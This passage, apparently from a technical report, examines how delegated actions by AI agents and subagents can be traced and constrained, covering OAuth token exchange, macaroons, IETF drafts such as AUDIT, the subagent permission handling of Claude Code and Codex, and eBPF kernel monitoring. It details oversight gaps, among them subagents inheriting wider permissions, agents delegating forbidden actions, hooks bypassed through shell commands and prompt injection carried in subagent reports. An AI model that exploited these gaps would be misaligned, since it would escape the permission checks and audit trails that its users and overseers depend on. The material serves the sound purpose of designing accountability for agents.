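| `actor_token_type` | the kind of token that is | only with an actor token |
| `audience` or `resource` | the test-data service | no |
| `scope` | `tests.read` | no |
| `requested_token_type` | the kind of token wanted | no |

The response contains the new token, its type and usually its lifetime. If the server grants a different scope from the one requested, the response must also include the granted scope.

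The optional actor token matters most for tracing. Without it, the authorization server has no separate actor to add, so the new token lets the agent impersonate Alice. The test-data service receives only her identity, even if the authorization server has identified the requester as an agent. With an actor token, the authorization server can, depending on its policy, issue a delegation token that identifies both Alice and the agent acting for her.

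Alice's token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party allowed to become her actor. The server can check this claim before it approves an exchange.

### A token for Alice, her agent and a subagent

Decoded, the token from step 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://testdata.example",
  "scope": "tests.read",
  "exp": 1796482800,
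  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-7",
    "act": {
      "sub": "main-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The server at `login.example` issued the token for use at `testdata.example`. The token expires at 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The top-level `sub` is Alice, whose access the agents are using. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, `subagent-7`, and the one nested inside it identifies the earlier actor, `main-agent`. An impersonation token would have the same first five lines but no `act` claim.

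Using this token, the test-data service could record the originator and the route in one log entry, which no single entry did in the AWS example. But the route does not affect what the subagent may do, because Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

Suppose the service's rules bar `main-agent` from deleting test data but allow `subagent-7` to do it. If the subagent presents a token with the scope `tests.delete`, a service that follows the standard must ignore the main agent and allow the deletion. Under the intersection rule in *SARC*, the service would refuse it. The standard's approach is simpler for the service, which doesn't need rules for every agent that might appear further up the chain, but an agent could have a subagent do something the agent itself isn't allowed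 to do.

The list of actors also depends on each agent making its own token exchange. If the subagent uses the main agent's token, the authorization server has no record that a subagent was involved, and the service will log the request under `main-agent`. Sharing the token would be easy on Alice's laptop, where one scaffold process runs both model sessions.

### Attenuation from hop to hop

The authorization server can limit the subagent by narrowing the scope at each exchange. Let $S_0$ be the scope Alice approved and $S_n$ the scope of the token after hop $n$. Attenuation requires

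$$S_n \subseteq S_{n-1} \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1.$$

If this holds at every hop, the last scope must lie within $S_0$.

Comparing a subagent's scope only with the user's original grant can miss an escalation. Suppose Alice approves reading, writing and deleting. The main agent passes on only reading, but the subagent then obtains a token for reading and writing. That scope is within what Alice approved, so the comparison reveals no problem, even though the subagent has regained a permission that the main agent withheld. To catch this, someone has to compare each scope with the one immediately before it.

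Jones and colleagues suggest limiting tokens' scope and lifetime to protect against abuse. However, their standard lets a client request any scope and lets the server decide what to grant, so a server can comply without enforcing attenuation.

Exchanging a token also leaves the original valid. If the subagent can read the main agent's broader token from a shared file or from memory, it can use that token instead of its own narrower one.

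### Macaroons

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, credentials that any holder can narrow without contacting a server.

A macaroon has an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The service that issues it keeps a secret key $k$. The signature uses a keyed hash function $H$, which is easy to calculate with the key but practically impossible to reverse. The service computes the first signature from the identifier, and each new caveat $c_i$ replaces the signature with another:

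$$s_0 = H(k, \mathrm{id}), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

Each holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one, so it never needs $k$. Suppose the test-data service gives Alice a macaroon for everything she can do there, and it passes through three hops:

| Hop | Caveat added | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to main agent | $c_1$: only the `test-data` folder | $\mathrm{id}, c_1, s_1$ |
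| 2. Main agent to subagent | $c_2$: only reading | $\mathrm{id}, c_1, c_2, s_2$ |
| 3. Subagent to test program | $c_3$: only before 15:00 | $\mathrm{id}, c_1, c_2, c_3, s_3$ |

When the test program makes a request, the service starts from $k$ and the identifier, recalculates all the signatures in order, and checks that the last one equals $s_3$. It then checks every caveat:

| Request | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Result |
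|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `test-data` at 14:30 | met | met | met | allowed |
| Delete from `test-data` at 14:30 | met | not met | met | refused |
| Read `billing` at 14:30 | not met | met | met | refused |
| Read `test-data` at 15:10 | met | met | not met | refused |

The test program can't remove the time limit, because a macaroon without $c_3$ needs the signature $s_2$, and the program has only $s_3$. Adding a caveat that allows requests until 17:00 wouldn't help either, since the service would still enforce $c_3$. If $C_n$ is the set of requests that satisfy caveat $n$, then

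$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cap C_n \subseteq S_{n-1},$$

so the construction itself guarantees attenuation, whatever the agents intend. The subagent still holds $s_2$, however, and can go on reading after 15:00.

Macaroons are less useful for attribution. The service can use the identifier to find the macaroon it issued to Alice, but the caveats don't show who added them. If a caveat restricted the macaroon to reading, the service couldn't tell whether Alice, the main agent or the subagent had added it. A basic macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. To reduce that risk, a caveat can require proof from another service, such as confirmation from a login service that a particular user is present.

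Only a party that knows $k$ can check the signature, so an outside auditor has to rely on the service.

### Drafts for actors and delegation records

In 2026 several groups published Internet-Drafts proposing additions to OAuth that would record more about each hop. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last at most six months unless someone updates them. Flanagan notes that the IETF's OAuth working group can discuss a draft without it being accepted as a standard.

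McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, deals with inconsistent use of the existing claims. The `act` claim appears in several kinds of token, but the standards don't fix a common way to represent an actor or to indicate what kind of actor it is, so companies rely on conventions of their own. McGuinness's working copy of the draft separates the parties as follows, with Alice's task as the example:

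| Claim | Meaning | Alice's task |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | the application registered with the authorization server | the scaffold |
| `sub` | the principal who authorizes the access | Alice |
| `act.sub` | the actor using that authority | `subagent-7` |
| `sub_profile` | the type of actor | an AI agent |

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that OAuth's developers have not always distinguished precisely between an application and one running copy of it. The distinction came up at an IETF meeting in November. If Alice's scaffold registers once, all her agents have the same `client_id`, and only `act.sub` distinguishes them.

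McGuinness also applies existing methods for tying a token to a cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key. The profile identifies the current actor more clearly but does not add a history of the permissions at each hop.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose that history. They object that `act` contains the actors' identities but not the limits on each one, and that the authorization server writes it without any confirmation from the agents. Their `delegation_chain` claim is a list of records, one for each hop between agents:

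| Part of the record | When the main agent delegates to the subagent | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `delegator_id`, `delegatee_id` | main agent, subagent | yes |
| `delegation_timestamp` | time of the hand-off | yes |
| `scope` | `tests.read` | no |
| `delegated_policy` | a finer rule, such as one named data set | no |
| `root_evidence_ref` | pointer to the record of Alice's consent | in some cases |
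| `delegator_signature` | main agent's signature | recommended |
| `as_signature` | authorization server's signature | yes |

The server must not widen the scope at any hop. It can also pause a hand-off until Alice approves it, for instance when her agent delegates to another agent for the first time or the work is high-risk.

With both signatures, neither the server nor the main agent can invent a hop alone, and the main agent's operator can't easily deny a real one later. The protection is weaker if one scaffold process holds the keys of all Alice's agents, because that process can sign for any of them. A signature also doesn't show that Alice wanted the delegation, since a main agent that misread her request could still produce a valid one.

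The `scope` field is optional in each record. If the records omit it, the list still proves who handed work to whom, and the token's own scope shows what the last agent may do, but neither shows what the earlier agents could do. An investigator would then have to trust that the server narrowed the scope at each handoff. Including `scope` in every record would let the investigator check this.

Finer policies can describe a delegation more precisely. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the rule permits only an inventory check of item 123. But it may be hard for a server to confirm that one set of programmed rules never allows more than another, whereas it can easily compare two lists of scopes. Liu and colleagues leave the comparison method to each implementation.

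The draft by Liu and colleagues covers only chains that form a single line. If two subagents both pass work to a third agent, the history has two branches that meet, and the draft leaves that case to future extensions. A concern with any such design is that someone could combine records from different chains into a history that never happened.

A separate draft by Prasad and colleagues, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, concerns the list of actors. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) names the draft's claims and nested `act` as candidates for a common format.

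| Mechanism | What it adds | Who must be trusted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with `act` | user, current actor and earlier actors | authorization server | standards-track document since January 2020 |
| Macaroons | restrictions that any holder can add | service that issues and checks the macaroon | research design from 2014 |
| McGuinness's actor profile | consistent claims and a type for each actor | authorization server | individual draft of April 2026, due to expire on 1 November |
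| Liu and colleagues' delegation records | identities, time and optional limits for each hop | authorization server, though agents' signatures reduce this | individual draft of June 2026, due to expire on 8 December |

### The AUDIT proposal

These tokens record what the authorization server approved. To find out what happened next, an investigator also needs records from Alice, her agents and the services they used. Kühlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT propose a common framework for such records, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability).

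In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

Under AUDIT, each participant would record its own part. Interaction records would show what the user asked for or approved. Action records would show what an agent did, such as calling a calendar service, and the service would also make its own record of the request. Delegation records would show the authority one party gave another, and authorization transition records would show changes in permissions, such as a new approval or an expiry. A shared trace ID would link all the records.

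Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records illustrate how an auditor could use this. All three have the same trace ID:

| Time | Event | Scope in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `agent-42` creates a calendar event for `user-123` | `calendar.write` |
| 10:01 | `agent-42` delegates to `agent-sub-1` | `email.send` |
| 10:02 | `user-123` approves a change of permissions | from `calendar.read` to `calendar.read` and `calendar.write` |

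In a real case, these records would raise two questions. The agent seems to have had write access to the calendar two minutes before the user approved it. It also gave its subagent permission to send email, although none of the samples shows the agent holding that permission, so

$$\{\texttt{email.send}\} \not\subseteq \{\texttt{calendar.write}\}.$$

The samples are separate illustrations of record formats, so the mismatches are probably accidental. The mismatches still show why an auditor needs records of the delegation and the changes in authority as well as the action.

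The draft's sample token also supports McGuinness's complaint about inconsistent claims. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the user is the `sub` of any token issued for the task, but the sample token's `sub` is `agent-42`, and the user appears only in a list called `delegation_chain`. Liu and colleagues use the same name for their claim, but their list starts with the most recent hand-off, while this one starts with the user. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders. The two groups would need to settle such differences before one company's software could read another's records.

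Under AUDIT, an auditor would compare the agent's own account with records from the services, preferably in a store run by someone else, rather than trusting it. Important records could also go into a transparency log, which only accepts additions and issues a receipt for each one, so that nobody can later deny its existence. None of this helps if a service refuses to record what it did or if the operators of all the systems collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz also leave real-time enforcement out of scope, so AUDIT would help attribute actions without adding any new constraint on them.

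Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session aimed at forming a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft were fellow proponents. The IETF declined on 6 July, and the request's published history gives no reason.

AUDIT got a session at the next opportunity, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to judge whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. It also included a talk on privacy and scope, and covered uses ranging from consumer agents to cloud provisioning. It is unclear whether the meeting led to an approved charter, so AUDIT should count as a proposal for now.

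### Agents' identities and users' privacy

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds a travel budget or buys something its user told it not to, a record of the parties and their authority would help decide who should pay. Services also need to recognise malicious requests and manage their resources, and may be able to offer agents a more efficient way to exchange information.

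These purposes require different information, and some don't require an identity. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent has permission without knowing who granted it. Macaroons allow this, since the test-data service can check every restriction without learning the names of the agents that added them.

The privacy objection is that a record of an agent's work can reveal a lot about its user. Websites can already track which airlines someone looks at, but Flanagan imagines a user who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets the user to a job interview without an employer finding out. If the request is sent with the agent's identity, it could expose the user's health, finances and plans. A shared identifier could also let separate companies link a person's activity across their services.

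Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that, in their own design, the identifier that lets an auditor follow a task across services also lets those services follow the user. W3C kept personal information out of its trace header, but AUDIT might add headers that identify the current actor and the party it acts for. Even a transparency log that contains only a hash, a short fingerprint of a record, reveals when an interaction took place.

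They suggest limiting the exposure by having an agent use a different identifier for each service, or by encrypting the shared one so that only a chosen auditor can read it. A service could still apply a quota to one user without knowing the user's name if it received the same identifier each time. Two services could not enforce a joint limit unless someone linked the identifiers they received for that user.

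A company could also replace the list of actors with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves its systems, and record what the code stands for in its own audit store. After an incident, the test-data service could give the code to Alice's employer, who could look up her name. This answers much of the privacy objection and still allows the request to be traced to its originator. It works only if the employer has kept the record and is willing to answer, which is least certain when the employer might have to pay for the damage.

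## How agent scaffolds record subagents and pass on limits, 2025 to 2026

An employer can trace an outside request back to Alice only if its own records cover the hand-offs between her agents. The scaffold has to make those records, because all her model sessions may share one process, one user ID and one key.

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can start subagents. Anthropic also offers the software behind Claude Code as the Agent SDK, a library developers can build into their own applications. Willison (2026) reported in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that Codex's subagents left preview on 16 March 2026, and called them very similar to Claude Code's.

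According to Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's *Subagents*, the scaffolds differ more in their defaults than in their designs. The table below mentions `CLAUDE.md` files, which hold standing instructions for a project, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The details on Codex date from May and June 2026, so its defaults may have changed since.

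| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to start a subagent | the agent or the user | the user |
| Link to the parent | ID of the tool call that started the subagent | ID of the parent's thread |
| Instructions | a task message from the parent, and usually `CLAUDE.md` files | a prompt from the parent, and the agent file's instructions |
| Tools | most of the parent's, unless the definition changes them | the parent's MCP servers and skills, unless the agent file changes them |
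| Permissions | the parent's rules, and usually its permission mode | the parent's sandbox and live settings |
| Layers of subagents allowed | 3 | 1 |
| Subagents or threads at once | 20 | 6 |
| Spending | one optional cap for a whole query, in the Agent SDK | a token budget, which subagents may or may not share |

### Finding a subagent's parent

In Claude Code, an agent starts a subagent with a tool call named `Agent`. The `parent_tool_use_id` field links the subagent's messages to that call, according to Anthropic's guide to subagents in the SDK. An investigator who finds a suspicious command in a subagent's messages can therefore look up the call that started the subagent, see which agent made it, and repeat this until they reach the main conversation. Unlike a Unix parent process ID, this link doesn't change when the parent finishes.

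The TypeScript version of the SDK adds `agent_id`, which identifies the subagent. The ID stays the same if someone resumes the subagent later, so it links the earlier and later work. Names are less reliable because a new agent can take the name of an old one. Before Claude Code delivers a message by name, it checks whether the name still refers to the agent it reached earlier in the conversation. If the name now refers to a different agent, Claude Code does not send the message.

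In an interactive session, one subagent can resume another that it didn't start, and the resumed subagent then reports to the one that resumed it. The original `Agent` call still shows who started the resumed subagent, but an investigator needs the message that resumed it to find out who requested the latest work.

Most of the detail is in the subagents' own transcripts. Only a subagent's final message goes back to its parent, which may summarise it further before Alice reads it. Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default. A company that expects to investigate incidents months later has to extend that period or copy the files elsewhere.

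It could also keep its own log through hooks, code that the scaffold runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude Code gives a hook the `agent_id` and type of the subagent that triggered it. If a hook crashes before a tool call, the call normally continues to the usual permission checks, so a faulty logging hook could miss an action that went ahead. Recent versions of the SDK let developers block the action instead.

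Codex calls each conversation a thread and gives every subagent its own. The information attached to a subagent's thread includes `parent_thread_id` and the subagent's depth, role and nickname, according to HexDocs' *Codex.Protocol.SubAgentSource*, which documents a third-party library for Codex. The library allows any of these to be empty. luna-shi, who blogs about Codex's source code, describes the result as a tree of named threads, with paths such as `/root/test_worker`.

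In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the parent's thread has a matching record, a `collabToolCall` item that contains the sender's thread ID and can include the new thread's ID and the prompt. An investigator can read the prompt to see whether the main agent passed on a rule that Alice had stated.

When a program requests stored threads from the Codex server, the server by default lists only those that people started from the command line or the VS Code editor. Subagent threads are easy to overlook because the program has to request them specifically.

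Codex's hooks also identify subagents, but less completely. OpenAI's *Hooks* states that the hooks that run when a subagent starts and ends receive the parent's session ID and the subagent's ID and type. The fields listed for the hook that runs before a tool call include a turn ID and a call ID, but no subagent ID. Someone who logs tool calls with this hook may have to use the turn ID to work out which subagent made each call.

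Staff at Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, confirmed a fault that left subagent records with no link to the parent. A subagent's record can still show what it did, but an investigator has to infer who asked for the work from the timing or the wording of the task. That is close to guesswork if a parent starts five similar subagents at once. The investigator also can't add up a whole task's usage from the records alone. It is unclear whether Cursor has fixed the fault, so a team that depends on these records should start a subagent and check that its record links to the parent.

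### The task message and the standing instructions

An ordinary new Claude subagent relies on the task message to learn what Alice wanted, including her rule about the billing database. A link to the parent doesn't contain this information. Anthropic advises including in the message any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs.

Claude Code normally loads the project's `CLAUDE.md` files into a new subagent, so the subagent gets the rules in those files however the main agent words its instructions. Two built-in research subagents, Explore and Plan, start without the files to save time and money, and anyone who defines a custom subagent can leave out most of them too.

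The main exception to starting fresh is a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation. (The name comes from the same idea as Unix's `fork`, but no new process is necessarily involved.) Claude can start forks without being asked, because Anthropic has turned them on by default. Where Alice puts her rule therefore matters:

| Where Alice puts the rule | Ordinary new subagent | Explore or Plan | Fork |
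|---|---|---|---|
| Her conversation with the main agent | only if the task message repeats it | only if the task message repeats it | included |
| A `CLAUDE.md` file | normally included | left out at the start | included |
| A deny rule in the permission settings | enforced | enforced | enforced |

Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach a subagent, because the main agent still has the full `CLAUDE.md` when it reads the subagent's results. This is reasonable for a rule about how to format a report, but not for a rule about what not to touch, because the subagent has already acted by the time the main agent reads its report. Anthropic recommends that users restate any rule that must reach the subagent when they ask Claude to delegate.

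Even then, Claude writes the task message. With three layers of subagents, a rule from the conversation has to survive three rewrites. Suppose each agent includes it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches a given subagent at the bottom is

$$0.9^3 = 0.729.$$

If that layer had 27 subagents, about seven on average would start work without the rule. The 0.9 figure is only an illustration, but experiments have tested how often agents lose instructions this way.

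Developers who run Claude Code without an interactive session can avoid the rewrites by supplying text that the software adds to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) of every subagent, including nested ones. Forks don't receive this text because they reuse the conversation's own system prompt. The scaffold copies the rule exactly, but that doesn't guarantee that the subagent will follow it.

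A subagent that has read a malicious web page could return a report containing instructions meant for the main agent. Claude Code labels the report as subagent output that carries no authority from the user, and it marks some kinds of text that imitate the scaffold's own messages. A message from an agent never counts as Alice's approval of a pending permission request. The scan for imitated messages doesn't determine whether the report is malicious, so Anthropic still relies on permissions and sandboxing to limit what the main agent does with it.

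### Where inheritance breaks attenuation

A Claude subagent inherits the parent's permission rules, but its definition can change other limits. In particular, it can set a permission mode, which controls when the software asks Alice before acting. Whether the setting takes effect depends on the main conversation:

| Main conversation | Subagent's definition | What the subagent uses |
|---|---|---|
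| `default` (asks for permission) | `acceptEdits` (edits files in the project without asking) | `acceptEdits` |
| `default` | `bypassPermissions` (skips permission prompts) | `default` |
| `acceptEdits` | `default` | `acceptEdits` |
| `plan` (explores without editing) | `acceptEdits` | `plan` |

If Alice has asked Claude Code to check with her before each edit, a subagent whose definition uses `acceptEdits` can still edit without asking, which breaks attenuation. Alice may not have chosen that setting herself, because teams often share these definitions with a project's code. If her main conversation already accepts edits automatically, she can't use the permission mode to make one subagent more cautious. She would have to remove the editing tools and the shell from its tool list, since shell commands can also change files.

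The rule against raising a subagent to `bypassPermissions` applies only from version 2.1.267. In earlier versions, a definition could switch off prompts for a subagent while its parent still had them.

A subagent can also have tools that the main agent lacks, because its definition may connect it to an MCP server that the main conversation can't use. Anthropic presents this as a way to keep tool descriptions out of the main conversation, and confining a powerful tool to one specialised subagent can also be good security practice. But the main agent can then get work done with a tool it doesn't have by delegating to the subagent. An auditor who compares only the main agent's tools with what happened could wrongly conclude that someone else acted.

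When a background subagent needs permission for an action, Claude Code shows the user the request and the subagent's name. If the user allows that kind of action for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation and everything else in the session, even if the user meant to trust only the subagent that asked.

In Codex, a subagent inherits the current sandbox policy, but a custom agent's file can replace that policy, for example to make a reviewer read-only. OpenAI doesn't state that the file may only narrow access. When Codex starts a subagent, it also reapplies any choices the user made during the session, even if the agent's file has different defaults.

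Suppose Alice has a custom reviewer that should only read files, but she starts Codex with `--yolo`, which removes the sandbox and approval prompts. Under OpenAI's rule, her live choice takes precedence, so the reviewer runs without a sandbox. The same rule helps if she tightens the settings during a session, because subagents that start afterwards receive the tighter settings. OpenAI says Codex applies the settings when it starts a subagent, so it is unclear whether a change affects subagents that are already running.

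### Limits on the programs a subagent starts

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask before crossing them. As in Claude Code, the boundaries also apply to programs Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners.

By default, the local version of Codex blocks network access for these programs, so Alice's test program couldn't call the cloud service at hand-off 5 unless she allowed it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work. A test program therefore wouldn't find those secrets, but it could still find a key that someone had left in the project's files.

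The sandbox also protects some of the files that define its own limits. Even when Codex can write to a project, the project's `.codex` folder is read-only, so a sandboxed command can't rewrite the custom agent definitions stored there.

When an unattended run needs a new approval but cannot request it, Codex refuses the action and returns an error to the parent. This is the safer default, but a user can also have a separate reviewer agent answer approval requests, so an approval doesn't necessarily mean a person agreed to the action. Codex's exported telemetry records whether a decision came from the user or from configuration, which should help an investigator if someone turned the telemetry on beforehand.

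Hooks protect less than a sandbox because they cover only the calls they intercept. OpenAI describes the Codex hook that runs before tool calls as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, since Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. Anthropic similarly notes that a hook that stops Claude's editing tools from changing a file doesn't run if Claude changes the file with a shell command.

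### Steering an agent and stopping it

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than earlier models. When a developer uses Claude Code's standard system prompt with that model, the software adds a line telling it not to start subagents unless someone asks. Anthropic warns that such instructions only steer Claude and advises developers to set limits as well.

The difference lies in what happens if the model ignores the instruction. If Alice writes "use no more than two layers of subagents" and an agent in the second layer decides it needs help, nothing in that sentence prevents it from starting another. If she sets the depth limit to two, Claude Code removes the `Agent` tool from subagents in the second layer. The agent has to do the work itself. (A fork keeps the tool, but gets an error when it tries to use it.)

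The limit on simultaneous subagents works through an error. When 20 are already running, another `Agent` call fails, and the error tells Claude not to retry. But Anthropic lists several ways for a session to exceed 20:

- Claude Code doesn't check the limit when someone resumes a finished subagent.
- A fork that the user starts takes up a place but can't be refused one.
- Sessions with a setting called `ultracode` ignore the limit.
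- Workflows and agent teams, which are separate features for coordinating many agents, have limits of their own.

There is also no limit on the total number of subagents over a session, so running twenty at a time can add up to hundreds by the end of the day.

Codex has tighter default limits, with a depth of one, so the main agent can have subagents but they cannot have their own. OpenAI advises users to keep that default unless they need deeper delegation, because a broad instruction to delegate could otherwise repeat at every layer. It also notes that the cap of six open threads doesn't remove the extra cost of deeper delegation.

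An experimental Codex feature shows why. It reads a spreadsheet and starts one worker for each row, with a default time limit of 30 minutes per worker. For a spreadsheet with 200 rows, the most working time this permits is

$$200 \times 0.5 = 100\ \text{hours}.$$

If six workers run at a time, the job could last about 17 hours without any worker exceeding its limit. But this feature's records are unusually clear. The results file gives each row's job ID, item ID, status and last error, so Alice can tell which worker handled which row.

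### Forty agents and a five-dollar cap

Cost grows quickly with depth. If every agent starts $b$ subagents and the tree goes $d$ layers below the main agent, the number of agents is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1} \qquad (b > 1).$$

With three subagents per agent and Claude Code's default depth of three, that makes

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40.$$

Suppose a developer wrote a scaffold that gave each agent its own $1 allowance:

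| Deepest layer | Agents in that layer | Agents in total | Most they may spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent only | 1 | 1 | $1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | $4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | $13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | $40 |

Forty agents can run up a $40 bill while each stays within its $1 limit, which a user who saw "$1 per agent" in the settings might not expect. This is a copied quota, like the memory limit that each child process receives from `fork`.

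The Agent SDK uses a shared quota instead. Each subagent's model requests count toward the cost of the whole query, and in Anthropic's example the software stops the query when the estimated total reaches $5, however many subagents there are. Forty agents spending equally would have about 12.5 cents each, but one of them can use nearly all of the $5 and leave the others unable to finish.

The total can end above the $5 cap. Anthropic says only that the reported cost will be at or above the cap, but a likely reason is that the cost of a model request can't be calculated until the request finishes. If 20 subagents each had a 10-cent request under way when the total reached the cap, finishing those requests would add $2. A developer with a firm $5 limit can reduce this risk by setting a lower cap or allowing fewer subagents at once.

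The main agent has 39 subagents below it, and only 20 can run at a time. This limit would slow the tree down but wouldn't reduce the bill if Claude started the rest later. Claude Code also has an optional limit on the number of turns each subagent takes, where a turn is roughly one round of model output and tool use. Each subagent gets its own copy of this limit too, so at 25 turns each, 39 subagents could take 975 turns, and Claude can resume a subagent that has reached its limit. Anthropic lists no spending cap among the settings for an individual subagent.

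Codex may have gained a cap similar to the SDK's on 18 June 2026, when it merged *add rollout token budget configuration* (rka-oai, 2026). Codex uses "rollout" for the saved record of a thread, and every subagent has its own thread, so it's unclear from the name whether a parent and its subagents share one budget or each get a full one. With separate budgets, the tree of 40 agents could use 40 times as many tokens.

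All these caps apply only to model usage, so they don't cover cloud charges on the account of Alice's team. A query could stop at its $5 cap while a server that one of its commands had started kept running all weekend.

The shared cap also works if Alice doesn't know which subagent spent the money. She needs a more detailed record to find that out and to connect each subagent's model usage with the programs it ran.

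### From the subagent's trace to the test program's

Claude Code can provide one in the form of a trace. Anthropic's guide to monitoring describes spans for each turn of the agent's work, each request to the model and each tool call. A subagent's spans appear inside the span for the tool call that started it. For Alice's failing test, a simplified trace could look like this:

```text
claude_code.interaction           Alice's request
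├─ claude_code.llm_request        main agent decides to delegate
└─ claude_code.tool               main agent starts subagent
   ├─ claude_code.llm_request     subagent chooses a command
   └─ claude_code.tool            subagent runs the command
      ├─ ...blocked_on_user       wait for permission
      └─ ...execution             command runs
         └─ test program's span
```

The model-request spans normally include token counts, so Alice could add up each subagent's usage. The separate span for the permission wait shows when the software stopped for an answer.

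The last line comes from the test program, which Claude Code can't observe in the same way. Claude Code can connect the two by putting the trace identifier in the environment variable `TRACEPARENT` for each shell command. The variable holds the same information as W3C's `traceparent` header. Child processes normally inherit it, so the identifier can reach the test program even if the shell command starts several other programs first. The test program must use tracing software that reads the variable and creates a span.

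A company could also start the trace in an application that calls Claude Code through the Agent SDK. The SDK passes the application's trace identifier to Claude Code, so the agent's work appears inside the application's trace. An interactive session ignores any identifier it receives this way, so Alice's session at her own terminal would start a new trace.

Claude Code's telemetry is off by default. A developer has to turn it on, choose where to send the data and enable tracing, which Anthropic still labels as beta. If the collector is unavailable, Claude Code keeps running and normally drops the data without reporting an error. Killing the process can also lose data that is waiting to be sent. Codex's telemetry is off by default too, and OpenAI warns that it can't reach an outside collector if the user has turned off the program's network access.

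A complete trace may still not identify the originator. Claude Code labels its events with the identity behind the credential it uses to call Anthropic. That may be enough when Alice works on her own laptop. But if a company runs one agent service for 1,000 customers, every event carries the company's identity. Anthropic advises developers to attach the customer's identity to each query themselves.

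A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that was already running, or that is on another machine, doesn't inherit the variable. The July 2026 MCP specification covers trace context in MCP messages, so a tool call can carry the identifier to the server instead. A server that supports this can place its work under the subagent's tool call in the trace. If that server starts a program without passing on the identifier, the trace ends at the server, and the operating system may have the only record of what the program did.

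## Watching agents' child processes from the operating system, 2025 to 2026

Every program on a machine starts through the kernel, whether or not it has a trace identifier. A monitor inside the kernel can therefore record programs that are never reported to the scaffold.

When a command in Alice's transcript runs, it makes system calls, which are requests for the kernel to start a program, open a file or make a connection. *AgentSpy* (2026), which compares how agents behave from run to run, logs these calls. In one case, the agent's own record listed a single action, a short piece of code. The system-call log showed that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles.

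The kernel's record, by contrast, contains the 35 connections but not the reason for them. Since 2025, several research groups have built tools that try to join the two kinds of record.

### eBPF

CamFlow also recorded events inside the kernel, but its users had to run a modified kernel. The newer tools use eBPF, which the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF Userspace API* describes as a way to extend the running kernel without changing its source code. The name originally stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but eBPF now does much more than filter packets.

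According to the *eBPF Documentation*, a program gets into the kernel like this:

1. A process asks the kernel to load the program. The process normally needs root access or a specific privilege.
2. A verifier checks that the program will always finish, stay within its permitted memory and not be too complex to analyse.
3. The kernel translates the program into machine code and attaches it to a hook, such as a particular system call.
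4. The program runs each time that event occurs. It can store results in a map, a data structure that ordinary programs can also read.

eBPF programs can also attach to functions inside ordinary software. This is useful for watching agents, because the model usually runs on another company's server and the traffic is encrypted. A probe on the function that encrypts outgoing data can copy a prompt just before encryption, and a probe on the decrypting function can copy the response.

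The verifier checks that a program is safe to run, not what it is for, so a monitor that copies every prompt can pass as easily as one that counts processes. The privilege requirement gives some protection against tampering, because an agent running under Alice's ordinary account normally can't switch off a monitor that an administrator loaded, though an agent with root access could.

### AgentSight

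*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that collects two streams of events. One contains the text of the agent's model requests and responses, and the other contains kernel events such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks the agent's descendant processes and discards events from all others.

A separate program then links each model response to the actions that followed it, using three clues:

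- **Lineage:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the action came within a short window after the response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a command, file name or web address in the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose a response tells the scaffold to run Alice's billing tests, and a child of the scaffold starts that command 50 milliseconds later. All three clues link the command to the response. If the test program opens an unexpected file four minutes later, the timing no longer helps, but the process tree still connects the file to the command.

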